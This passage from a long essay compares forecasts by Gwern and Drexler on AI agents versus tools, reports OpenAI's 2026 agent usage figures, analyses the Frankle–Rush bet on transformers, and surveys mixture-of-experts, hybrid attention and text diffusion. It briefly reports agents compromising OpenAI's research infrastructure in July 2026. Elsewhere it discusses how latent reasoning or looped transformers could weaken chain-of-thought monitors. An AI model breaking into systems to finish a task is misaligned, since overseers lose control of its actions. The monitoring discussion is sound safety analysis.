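The second half of the essay argues that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It can also do better by choosing what to learn from. Suppose a system must find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. With examples chosen at random, it needs on the order of a thousand labels. If it picks each example itself, it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval every time. Ten labels are then enough, because each one halves the interval and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

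Gwern applied the same reasoning to how long a system computes on a hard input, which training settings it tries, which experiments it runs and how engineers design its network. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing games and learning from positions that no human game contained. On this argument, competition would favour agents because they would be cheaper to use and better at thinking.

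This second argument has two weaknesses. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a developer needs to know which is better for a given budget. Gwern conceded that agents could need much more computing power to train. He also defined "action" so broadly that a network's attention to one part of its input counts as a small act of choice. By that standard, a transformer that only predicts text is already partly an agent, which makes the claim hard to disprove.

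### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, predicted in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that competition would lead companies to automate the tasks of AI research one by one. The development process would eventually be able to supply an AI service for almost any purpose, including developing new services. Together, these services would have general intelligence without any single system needing to have it. Drexler called this model "comprehensive AI services".

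Drexler's forecast included agents as products with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars. He doubted the value of one self-improving agent with every ability and its own broad goals. He argued that customers pay for particular services, and that no service needs every ability. Engineers also build complex systems by combining parts. A car that takes spoken instructions would have separate components for speech, vision and planning, and its makers could test each one on its own. Combining everything in a single agent would only hide that complexity.

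Drexler also distinguished tactical from strategic decisions. Tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, reward speed, so competitors will hand them to machines. Strategic decisions leave more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people excellent options to choose from. He therefore expected leaders to keep their authority without falling behind their competitors.

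It is not entirely clear how far Drexler meant this as a forecast. His slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) describe the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He also thought people would probably build general agents unless someone prevented it, because so many wanted to. His claim that the practical incentives to build them were weak is therefore compatible with a high probability that they would eventually exist.

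Gwern and Drexler agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. Gwern was concerned with the drawbacks of keeping a person in the process, and Drexler with the drawbacks of putting every ability into one system. A narrow service that acts without human approval would avoid both problems.

### What developers built

The first general-purpose systems were tools. GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT wrote text, and a person decided what to do with it. In 2023, programmers connected GPT-4 to software that fed the model's plans back to it and carried them out. These early agents attracted a lot of interest but often got stuck repeating the same steps.

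Compounding errors explain much of the delay. If any mistake ruins a task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but long tasks still require much more reliability than single answers do. Gwern had said that buyers would prefer agents unless they were "considerably worse", which they were in 2023.

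From 2024, developers used the kind of reward training behind o1 to make models better at long tasks with tools such as web browsers and code editors. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says they did so because agents made business sense and users wanted them. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* said that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". The programmer Simon Willison wrote that new models released that month by OpenAI and Anthropic made much harder coding problems feasible (Willison, January 2026). In September 2026, he called 2026 the year in which programming with agents "really took off", at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else (Willison, September 2026).

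The most detailed figures on this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers the company's own research staff. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour workdays) for every workday of human labour, which is possible because agents work in parallel. A growing number of researchers ran four or more at once, including subagents started by other agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the staff's total working time. Running time doesn't measure useful work, however, since an agent can spend hours on something that fails.

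A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimates how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

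Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

These estimates cover tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. The table understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. OpenAI's September figures relied on an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The same figures show that agents still needed help, since people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

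Spending is further evidence of demand for agents. In August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that growth had recently reached that rate, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, mentions a peak of $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and has an interest in promoting them, so other companies may value agents less. Still, an employer is unlikely to let staff spend this much on something that saves them no time.

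### Judging the forecasts

None of the four writers gave a date or a probability, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| | Direction | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Right until about 2023, then wrong | Undated | Right that execution can be a separate step, wrong about scored and explained options |
| Yudkowsky, 2012 | Right | Undated | Little said |
| Gwern, 2016 | Right | Undated, and easy to read as soon | Right about what agents would do, less so about how they would learn |
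| Drexler, 2019 | Right about automated research, mostly wrong about demand for general agents | Undated, but services did come first | Right about many parts, wrong about specialised ones |

Karnofsky's two-step program partly matches how language models are used. A language model only produces text, even when that text is a command to delete a file. Separate software carries out the command, and it can require a person's approval first. The same model can therefore be a tool in one product and an agent in another, much as he described. Users of coding agents also tend to drop the approval steps as they gain confidence, which resembles the gradual loosening he expected. But a language model doesn't list its options with a score for each, so the person who approves a command sees much less of the reasoning than Karnofsky hoped.

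He went wrong by basing his forecast on what was technically possible. Almost any program could run as a tool, but buyers might not want to keep it that way. Yudkowsky's short argument about the cost of advice was a better basis for a forecast.

Gwern's first argument has held up well. The second is harder to judge, because pretraining on text is the kind of passive learning that his essay ranks below learning by action. An investor who read it in 2016 could reasonably have backed OpenAI's game-playing agents. The essay now states that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", which fits what happened. But Gwern has revised this essay too, so he may have added that sentence in hindsight.

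Agents have begun to do some of what Gwern described. OpenAI's researchers use them to run experiments and monitor training, but this work mostly improves the next model rather than the agents themselves. This is closer to Drexler's account, in which AI improves through a development process separate from its products. A company trains a model, fixes its weights and releases it, and the model then helps build its successor.

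Drexler was also right that capable systems would have many parts. A coding agent in 2026 combines a language model with software that runs its commands, a store of files, search tools and often several subagents, sometimes with another model monitoring for misbehaviour. Having separate parts lets an overseer limit access, record messages or have one component check another. Someone who pictured a single self-contained mind would have missed these opportunities. Drexler listed independent checks of this kind as a main advantage of his model.

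The parts differ from those Drexler expected, because many are copies of the same general model with different instructions. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for "a generic system". Yet developers now train generic systems and then give them all kinds of tasks. Drexler published in January 2019, a month before GPT-2, when translation, vision and game-playing still mostly needed separate networks. Pretraining on text later supplied many skills at once, which made general systems cheaper to build. The independent checks he described may be weaker because copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems.

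The evidence so far fits Drexler's remarks on strategy, but it is a weak test of them. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Drexler's claim, however, was about what leaders would do once AI made excellent strategic decisions, and if today's agents are poor at planning, nobody has yet faced that choice.

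He was too confident that optimisation would keep components on their tasks, because pressure for efficiency doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a system when that helps it complete its task. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that hosted its training environments. He did warn that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

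### Properties and mechanisms

These writers did better on what AI systems would do than on how they would work. Part of the reason is arithmetic. In the notation of the design distribution, the probability that a future system will be an agent is

P(agent) = Σ π(d), summed over every design d that acts for itself

The probability that some kind of agent will be built is the sum of the probabilities of each design, so it can never be smaller than the probability of any one design. If four kinds of agent each have a 20% chance, "some kind of agent" has an 80% chance, and a forecaster who names one of the four will probably be wrong. A fair comparison would need property forecasts as specific as the mechanism forecasts, for example that agents will complete half of all four-hour tasks by a certain year. None of the four writers made a property forecast that specific.

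Economic reasoning probably works better for forecasting a system's properties than its mechanisms. Buyers can tell whether a system saves them time, and they pay for that, but most neither know nor care how its layers pass information. Competition therefore pushes quite different designs towards the same useful behaviour. Developers do care about mechanisms, because these affect their costs, but forecasting their choices requires knowing details such as the hardware and the cost of switching designs.

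Gwern and Drexler both reasoned from competition, and both were broadly right that people would pay to have work done for them. They disagreed about what would be cheap to build. Drexler assumed that one system with many abilities would cost more than a set of specialists, while Gwern assumed that learning through action would beat learning from a fixed dataset. Both assumptions were reasonable at the time, but pretraining on text undermined them. Economic arguments are probably more reliable when they rest on what buyers want than when they rest on the relative cost of methods nobody has tried at scale.

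A safety researcher who accepted Gwern's first argument in 2016 could have prepared for systems that act without a human approving each action. Limits on access, reliable logs and ways to interrupt a running task would have been useful for almost any kind of agent. But the researcher could not have used the argument to decide whether to work on monitoring written reasoning, because an agent that saves its user time might or might not think in words.

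## The wager on whether transformers will still lead in 2027

Economic arguments leave open which mechanism developers will choose, but two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have made a public bet on whether transformers will still lead language processing on 1 January 2027. The bet was still unsettled as of 5 December 2026.

Frankle and Rush had made the wager by October 2022. Frankle was then chief scientist at MosaicML, which trained models for other companies. Rush taught at Cornell Tech and did research at Hugging Face, which publishes a widely used library of transformer models. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the same question, the proposition is that on the final date a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks. Frankle bet yes and Rush bet no. Neither mentioned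 the stakes when he explained his choice to interviewers.

### Two people who expected the same result

Rush gave his reasons to the linguist Chris Potts in Potts' *Podcast episode* (2022). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in their first five years, he had concluded that the core design had not changed in any important way. Progress had come from data, pretraining and extensions, and code from 2017 still looked much like current code. He wondered whether that would hold for another five years. He was also interested in S4, a state-space model that reads text by updating a running summary instead of comparing tokens. He wanted to believe that someone with a small budget, such as S4's developer Albert Gu, could still invent something radically new.

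When Potts suggested that Rush would win, Rush answered, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He said that very large models take years to plan, so their developers avoid major changes. He also described a loop in which chip makers design hardware for transformers, which makes alternatives harder to explore. He doubted that transformers were especially suited to language, because it would be a real coincidence if the architecture that ran fastest on existing chips were also the one best suited to it. On this view, Rush could lose the bet even if a better architecture exists by 2027.

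In Gradient Dissent's *Jonathan Frankle*, a podcast from about early 2023, Frankle pointed out that convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and recurrent networks had both lasted a very long time, and that good ideas of this kind are rare. He also said that attention was effective and, in very large models, took little compute compared with the layers around it, so there was little reason to replace it. In May 2023 he told Latent Space, in *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, that developers were still using the 2017 design after six years, and that another four didn't seem long.

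The case for Rush's side looked better that December. Tri Dao, who co-developed a state-space model called Mamba, said in *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI* (Lambert, 2023) that it matched or slightly outperformed some comparable transformers at sizes up to about 3 billion parameters. He called this a proof of concept. GPT-3, released three years earlier, was more than fifty times larger, and Rush had already explained why few companies would pay to try a new architecture at that scale.

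According to a machine-written summary on TubeGraph, Frankle said in an interview after the release of o1 that he still felt "very good" about the bet. He said the field took about a generation to move from the leading recurrent network to the transformer, and that newcomers are too quick to expect the next big thing. Neither man seems to have commented publicly on the bet in 2026.

Rush took the side he hoped would win, though he expected to lose. The bet is therefore not a sign that experts were evenly divided, and we can learn almost nothing from his choice about how likely he thought each outcome was. To find out what people thought likely, we have to look at forecasts that include a number.

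### One proposition, two crowds

In May 2024 two users, will_aldred and elifland, posted nearly the same question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus users submit probabilities, which the site combines. Manifold users instead trade shares for play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the answer is yes, so a price of 0.64 corresponds to a probability of 64%.

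| Date | Metaculus | Manifold | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% (13 forecasters) | | 76% |
| February 2025 | 90% (16 forecasters) | | 80% |
| August 2025 | | 56% (126 traders) | 85% |
| October 2025 | 98% (19 forecasters) | | 87% |
| April 2026 | | 64% (129 traders) | 92% |

The last column is a crude benchmark that ignores everything about AI. Suppose a design has led for t years, and we are looking at it at a random moment during its lead. The fraction of the lead that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the chance that the design leads for at least another s years is t / (t + s). The transformer dates from June 2017. At the start of April 2026, t was 8.8 and s was 0.75, which gives 92%.

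Metaculus began slightly below this benchmark, later rose well above it, and was still at 98% in November 2025. Manifold was about 30 points below the benchmark on both dates. The rule would have given Manifold's figure of 56% in October 2022, when the bet had more than four years left.

Thin trading explains part of the gap. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Manifold market gained three traders, and its total volume rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 mana. That increase is about twice the 1,000 mana each new user gets. Someone who believed the Metaculus figure of 98% could have bought shares at 0.64 and expected a 53% profit (0.98 / 0.64 = 1.53). In a large market with real money, traders would probably have kept buying until that profit disappeared, but few people bothered for play money that stays tied up until January. One early trader announced "strong principled reasons" for keeping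 the price at 50% for a day, apparently because of a pending subsidy.

The Metaculus forecast also deserves some suspicion, because its 98% combines the views of only 19 people. Metaculus showed 16 forecasters and 90% in both February and September 2025, so hardly anyone seems to have revisited the question in those seven months. A list of arguments on the page still named PaLM (2022) and Megatron (2021) as the leading models.

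The other likely cause is the wording. Let c be the probability that an ordinary transformer leads on the final date, h the probability that a hybrid model leads, and q the probability that the judges count a hybrid as "transformer-like". Then

P(yes) = c + hq

Suppose two crowds agree that c is 55% and h is 43%, leaving 2% for everything else. A crowd that is sure hybrids count will say 98%. A crowd that gives them only a 20% chance of counting will say 0.55 + 0.43 × 0.2, or 64%. These inputs are invented to match the observed figures, but they show that the two crowds could agree about the technology and still be 34 points apart. Traders on Manifold did ask about hybrids, and one who bet yes thought a combination would count as long as the added parts were not breakthroughs in themselves.

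### Scoring the forecasts

Two earlier questions asked whether transformers would still lead at the end of 2025. In October 2024, the 61 forecasters on Matthew_Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, gave a median probability of 85% and a mean of 84%. The AI researcher Leo Gao ran the other question on Manifold, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art).

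The answer to both should have been yes. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (June 2026) describes the transformer as the foundation of GPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other mainstream model. Companies don't publish full designs for these models, but no rival architecture had a serious claim to the lead.

The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, shows how much credit such a forecast earns. A forecast of 85% for something that happens scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is q, the expected score for stating p is

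q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

The 61 forecasters scored 0.0225, no better than a rule of thumb that uses no information about AI. In October 2024 the transformer was 7.3 years old and the question had about 1.2 years to run, so the rule gave 86% and would have scored about 0.02. This doesn't mean the forecasters lacked knowledge. Predicting that the leading design will still lead next year is usually right, but it fails when a forecast would have been most valuable, as it did in 2017.

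The Frankle–Rush question will be similarly uninformative if the answer is yes.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (Metaculus, November 2025) | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 64% (Manifold, April 2026) | 0.1296 | 0.4096 |

A yes would favour the Metaculus figure over Manifold's by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.98 to 0.64), while a no would favour Manifold's by 18 to 1 (0.36 to 0.02). A yes in January would therefore be weak evidence that Metaculus had the better forecasters, and weaker still because the two figures are from different dates.

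### Where a design category ends

The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like", but Frankle and Rush can settle a dispute by agreeing with each other. According to one trader who asked him, Rush would accept mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, as transformers. That was a significant concession, because the design has since become common. Rush was less sure about diffusion models, which refine a whole output step by step. He told Potts that he would have to talk to Frankle about those built mostly from transformer parts.

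Other markets have tried to define in advance what counts as a departure from transformers, and their definitions differ. Gao's market resolves to no only if the new design differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and close calls resolve to yes. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* also counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture, if the model is significantly better in some important respect. A successful hybrid could therefore count as a transformer in Gao's market and as a departure from transformers in Manifold's, which stood at 46% in August 2025 with three traders. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components a model must have, such as self-attention, but leaves the choice of model to the market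 creator's judgement. It stood at 63% by October 2025, with ten traders.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Ordinary attention turns its match scores into weights with a function called softmax. If an engineer removes the softmax, the output for token i is the sum of (q_i · k_j)v_j over all tokens j up to i, where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values. The same sum can be regrouped as

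q_i S_i, where S_i = S_{i−1} + k_iᵀ v_i

S is a table of numbers that the network updates once per token, as a recurrent network does. The two forms produce identical outputs, although the first looks like attention and the second like recurrence. Michael Poli, a researcher who also spoke to Lambert, said that this "linear attention", linear recurrent networks and state-space models share one underlying formulation. Abhinav Venigalla, Frankle's colleague at MosaicML, pointed out in the 2023 Latent Space interview that much of the bet "hinges on what counts as attention". Frankle joked that even a plain feedforward network is a transformer with very simple attention.

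Memory distinguishes transformers from their alternatives more clearly than the word "attention" does. Dao explained to Lambert that a transformer keeps an entry for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent network's memory stays the same size. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* also compares designs by what they store, and argues that the newer alternatives are much more similar to each other than to ordinary attention. By this test, linear attention counts as recurrent despite its name.

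Hybrids still don't fit, because they contain both kinds of layer. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining self-attention with state-space layers can balance quality and efficiency well, particularly on long texts. If one layer in eight uses full attention, the model's memory grows with the text, but much more slowly than a transformer's. Whoever writes the criteria has to choose a proportion, for example by counting a model as a transformer if at least half of the layers that pass information between tokens use full attention. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, but bettors would know what they were betting on. The rule would also need a procedure for models whose developers keep the proportion secret.

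### What "transformer" leaves undecided

Frankle seems very likely to win. If he does, someone who forecast this in 2022 will have been right about the architecture but might still have been badly wrong about how the models of 2026 worked. The bet doesn't cover training, where reinforcement learning for reasoning brought perhaps the largest change of the period. One Manifold trader sold a "no" position because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on training methods such as GRPO.

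The label covers a wide range of architectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times and presumably count as transformer-like. Companies are also considering larger changes. Huxiu reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to lead its architecture research, and describes a growing view that the next generation of models can't just be larger transformers. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (September 2026), Lorica interviewed the head of Pathway, a company trying to move from transformers to models that reason in latent space.

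A confident forecast that transformers will lead is little help in predicting how well a monitor that reads chains of thought will work, because transformers could reason in text or latently. The hypothetical monitor from earlier catches 90% of faults in models that reason in text and 50% in models with latent reasoning. If a forecaster gives transformers a 98% chance but doesn't know which way they will reason, the expected catch rate could be anywhere from 49% (0.98 × 50%, assuming the monitor catches nothing in the remaining 2% of cases) to 90%.

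A safety researcher who relies on readable reasoning might have preferred some outcomes in which Rush wins the bet to some in which Frankle does. The argument for monitoring was that a late layer can influence an early one only through the text the model has written. That is also true of a standard stack of state-space layers, because each layer passes its running summary forward to the same layer at the next token. But a looped transformer can send information from its last layer back to its first without writing anything.

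## Mixture-of-experts and cheaper attention: how new components are selected

Transformers may still lead in 2027, but some of their parts have changed a good deal since 2017. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of the designs of open models (those with published weights), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka remarks on how closely the models of 2024 and 2025 still resemble GPT-2 in overall structure.

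Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. Developers have found replacements for both that need less computation. Mixture-of-experts has replaced the single feedforward network in large open models, and linear attention is replacing standard attention in many layers. Text diffusion, which would change how a model generates text, has so far had only limited use.

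### How routing works

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feedforward networks. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token passes through all of these networks. A mixture-of-experts model has many feedforward networks, called experts, in each layer, and a small learned router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have more parameters without using more computation per token.

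DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 256 such experts in most layers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the routing rule. Let u be the list of numbers that represents a token, and e_i a learned list of the same length for expert i. The expert's score is

s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the eight to get a weight g_i. If F_i is the network of expert i, the layer's output is

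u + F_shared(u) + Σ g_i F_i(u)

The sum covers the eight chosen experts. The shared expert processes every token, and Raschka suggests that this means the other experts don't each have to learn the same common patterns.

In a smaller layer with four experts, the router picks two. If a token's scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the first two experts process it, with weights of 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43.

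Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a bias to each expert's score when ranking them. After each training step, it lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few. If the first expert's bias fell to −0.35, its ranking score would be 0.45 instead of 0.80, and the router would pick the second and third experts. The weights on their outputs would still come from the original scores.

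The word "expert" is a little misleading. Raschka cautions that experts' roles can overlap and that real specialisation is much less tidy than the description in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) of one expert for maths and another for coding.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (about 5.5%) for each token. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip hours, which DeepSeek values at $5.3 million. A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as many calculations and, at the same efficiency, would cost about $97 million to pretrain. This comparison overstates the saving, because the dense model would probably perform better, but it shows why the design appeals to developers who have to pay for chips.

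The saving doesn't extend to memory, because any expert might be needed for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to be kept in memory. A company that serves many users can spread the experts over many chips and keep those chips busy, but someone running a model on one machine gains much less.

### From 1991 to the open models of 2026

*Mixture of Experts*, an online primer, traces the idea to Jacobs and colleagues (1991), who combined several networks with a gate that set how much each contributed. In 2017, some months before the transformer appeared, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google put up to thousands of experts between the layers of a recurrent network and used only a few for each token. Google applied the idea to transformers in 2020 with its translation model GShard.

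Open language models adopted mixture-of-experts later. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives the figures for Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and the later figures come from DeepSeek and Raschka.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Late 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
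| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

By late November 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 93 models released that year. Sorting them by size shows where each component has spread:

| Total parameters | Models | Mixture-of-experts | Linear-attention or state-space layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 33 billion | 57 | 57 | 16 |
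| 33 billion or fewer | 36 | 14 | 8 |
| All | 93 | 71 (76%) | 24 (26%) |

Every model on Raschka's list with more than 33 billion parameters uses mixture-of-experts, and most of the smaller ones are dense, as one would expect from the memory requirement. The counts are rough evidence about the industry, because Raschka chooses which models to list and some companies appear many times.

Closed laboratories rarely disclose their designs, so this record relies heavily on open models. Raschka notes that even for GPT-6 Astra, the public has only unconfirmed reports about the architecture. Dubach writes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that over 60% of 2025's frontier models use mixture-of-experts, but he doesn't show how he counted. Epoch AI found that the best open models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That gap is small enough for open models to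 be informative, but companies with more chips and more users may choose different designs.

Mixture-of-experts should make little difference to a monitor that reads chains of thought, because routing doesn't add a new path for information to move between tokens. It is a bigger concern for researchers who study a model's internals, because a mechanism they find in one expert may be inactive on the next text they try.

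### Why long texts are expensive

When a transformer reads a text, it compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. A text of n tokens therefore takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and two million for 2,000. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also stores a key and a value for every token it has read, to avoid recomputing them.

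Linear attention avoids both problems because its running table, S, stays the same size however long the text is, as does the running summary in a state-space layer such as Mamba. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* gives formulas for the memory each approach needs. If the text has n tokens and each key and value is a list of d numbers, full attention stores 2 × n × d numbers and the table holds d², so full attention needs 2n/d times as much memory. With d = 128 and a text of 262,144 tokens, that is 4,096 times as much per layer.

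A table of fixed size can't keep every token separate. To look up a value, the model multiplies a query by the table, S, and gets the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one key returns exactly that key's value. But if each key is 128 numbers long, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to each other. With more tokens than that, some keys must overlap, and any lookup may include a little of other tokens' values.

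Newer versions manage the table better. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, first looks up what the table already holds for the new key and then writes only the difference:

S_i = αS_{i−1} + βk_iᵀ(v_i − αk_iS_{i−1})

Here α controls how much of its memory the model keeps, and β controls how strongly it writes new values. With β = 1 and a unit-length key, the new value fully replaces the old one stored under that key.

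In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested small models on artificial tasks, such as following a shuffled chain of links for several steps without writing the steps down. When the same helper layers were added to each design, full transformers could follow chains about twice as long as linear models. He attributed the gap to compression and retrieval errors that built up over the steps, rather than to a lack of memory.

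Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks because ordinary comparisons between small models are noisy. At 1.3 billion parameters, changing the random seed moved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, while changing the architecture moved it by only 1 or 2. A one-point win over transformers in a small test therefore gives a forecaster almost no evidence that a new design is better.

### How hybrids caught on

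Hybrid models mostly use layers that need less compute than full attention, and keep some full attention layers for exact lookup. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 60 layers in 15 groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full attention layer. Raschka considers this ratio more informative than the label "hybrid".

The memory saving is large. Raschka's figures imply that Qwen3.5 stores about 6 gigabytes of keys and values at 196,608 tokens. MiniMax M2.5, a smaller Chinese model released the same month with full attention in every layer, stores about 50 gigabytes.

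Few people would have confidently predicted this in 2023. By the middle of that year, Gwern had collected dozens of proposals for more efficient attention, dating back to 2018, and concluded that none had replaced standard transformers in more than a few niches. Raschka recalls that early versions of linear attention made models less accurate.

In 2025 several Chinese companies tried mixing linear and full attention layers. MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model, then returned to full attention in M2. The company had found that linear attention seemed fine on ordinary prompts but did poorly on reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Alibaba tried a hybrid in a side model, Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot tried one in Kimi Linear, which needed 75% less memory for keys and values and generated text up to six times faster. Late that year Raschka was still unsure whether Moonshot's next flagship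 model would use the design.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear. Alibaba had already moved the Qwen3-Next design into its main series with Qwen3.5. Side models such as Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next gave forecasters roughly six to nine months' notice, although a company can also test a design and then drop it, as MiniMax did.

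Hybrids became more common during 2026. They made up 8 of the 45 models that Raschka lists for January to June, and 16 of the 48 for July to November. At least five of those 16 came from groups that reused the designs of Qwen, Kimi or Nvidia's Nemotron, so the 16 models don't represent 16 independent judgements that hybrids are better.

Attention itself has survived. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 models, including older ones, and only one of them has no attention layers.

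Hybrids also have competitors. MiniMax's M3 uses sparse attention, in which each token attends only to a selected part of the earlier text. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has no recurrent layers but compresses what it stores, and needs a third as much memory per token as Qwen3.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro combines linear layers with sparse attention. A forecaster in 2023 could have been fairly sure that developers would find some way to process long texts with less compute or memory, since agents were bound to produce a lot of them. Predicting the method would have been much harder, as it was with the pressure towards agents.

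### Text diffusion, a rival with a niche

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, so it needs 2,000 steps to write 2,000 tokens. A text diffusion model might need only 64. It usually starts with a block of placeholder tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. Developers train it by hiding random tokens in real text and having it fill them in. Raschka points out that most such models are still transformers, but each token can also attend to later ones.

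Predicting several tokens at once can make them inconsistent. Raschka borrows an example from a paper called *ParallelBench*, in which a model must pick New York, New Orleans, Mexico City or Panama City. If all four are equally likely, the first word is "New" half the time and the second is "City" half the time. A model that samples the two words independently names one of the four cities only half the time, and its most common answer is "New City". Repeated passes let the model correct such mistakes, but each extra pass reduces the speed advantage.

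In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, built from its open model Gemma 4. Google's *DiffusionGemma* reports up to four times the speed on a single chip. Google says the quality is lower and recommends the standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most. DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% on the 2026 AIME mathematics exam, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4.

Diffusion's speed advantage depends on how many people are using the chip. To write one token for one user, a chip must read the model's active weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Diffusion uses the idle arithmetic units to work on 256 tokens at once. But a busy data centre already keeps those units occupied by serving many users together. Google warns that diffusion brings diminishing returns there and can raise costs. The companies with the largest models mostly serve them from busy data centres, so they would gain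 the least from diffusion.

The best case for diffusion comes from Inception, a start-up that sells diffusion language models. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that the company raised $50 million from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Ermon, who runs Inception, reports in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* a speed of 1,107 tokens per second and production use in search, voice and coding. One coding customer, Augment Code, cut the time for condensing long sessions from about 150 seconds to 27. Ermon compares Mercury's quality with that of other companies' low-cost models, not their best ones.

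None of the 93 models that Raschka lists for 2026 is a text diffusion model, though the list omits at least one that was released, DiffusionGemma. Customers pay for diffusion models in tasks where a short wait matters more than the best answer, but diffusion has not replaced the standard method.

### One developer's decision

A developer considering a new component has to weigh the possible saving against the cost of switching. To switch, the developer has to rewrite training and serving software, repeat old experiments and retrain staff, and it loses much of the money spent on this work if the design fails at full size.

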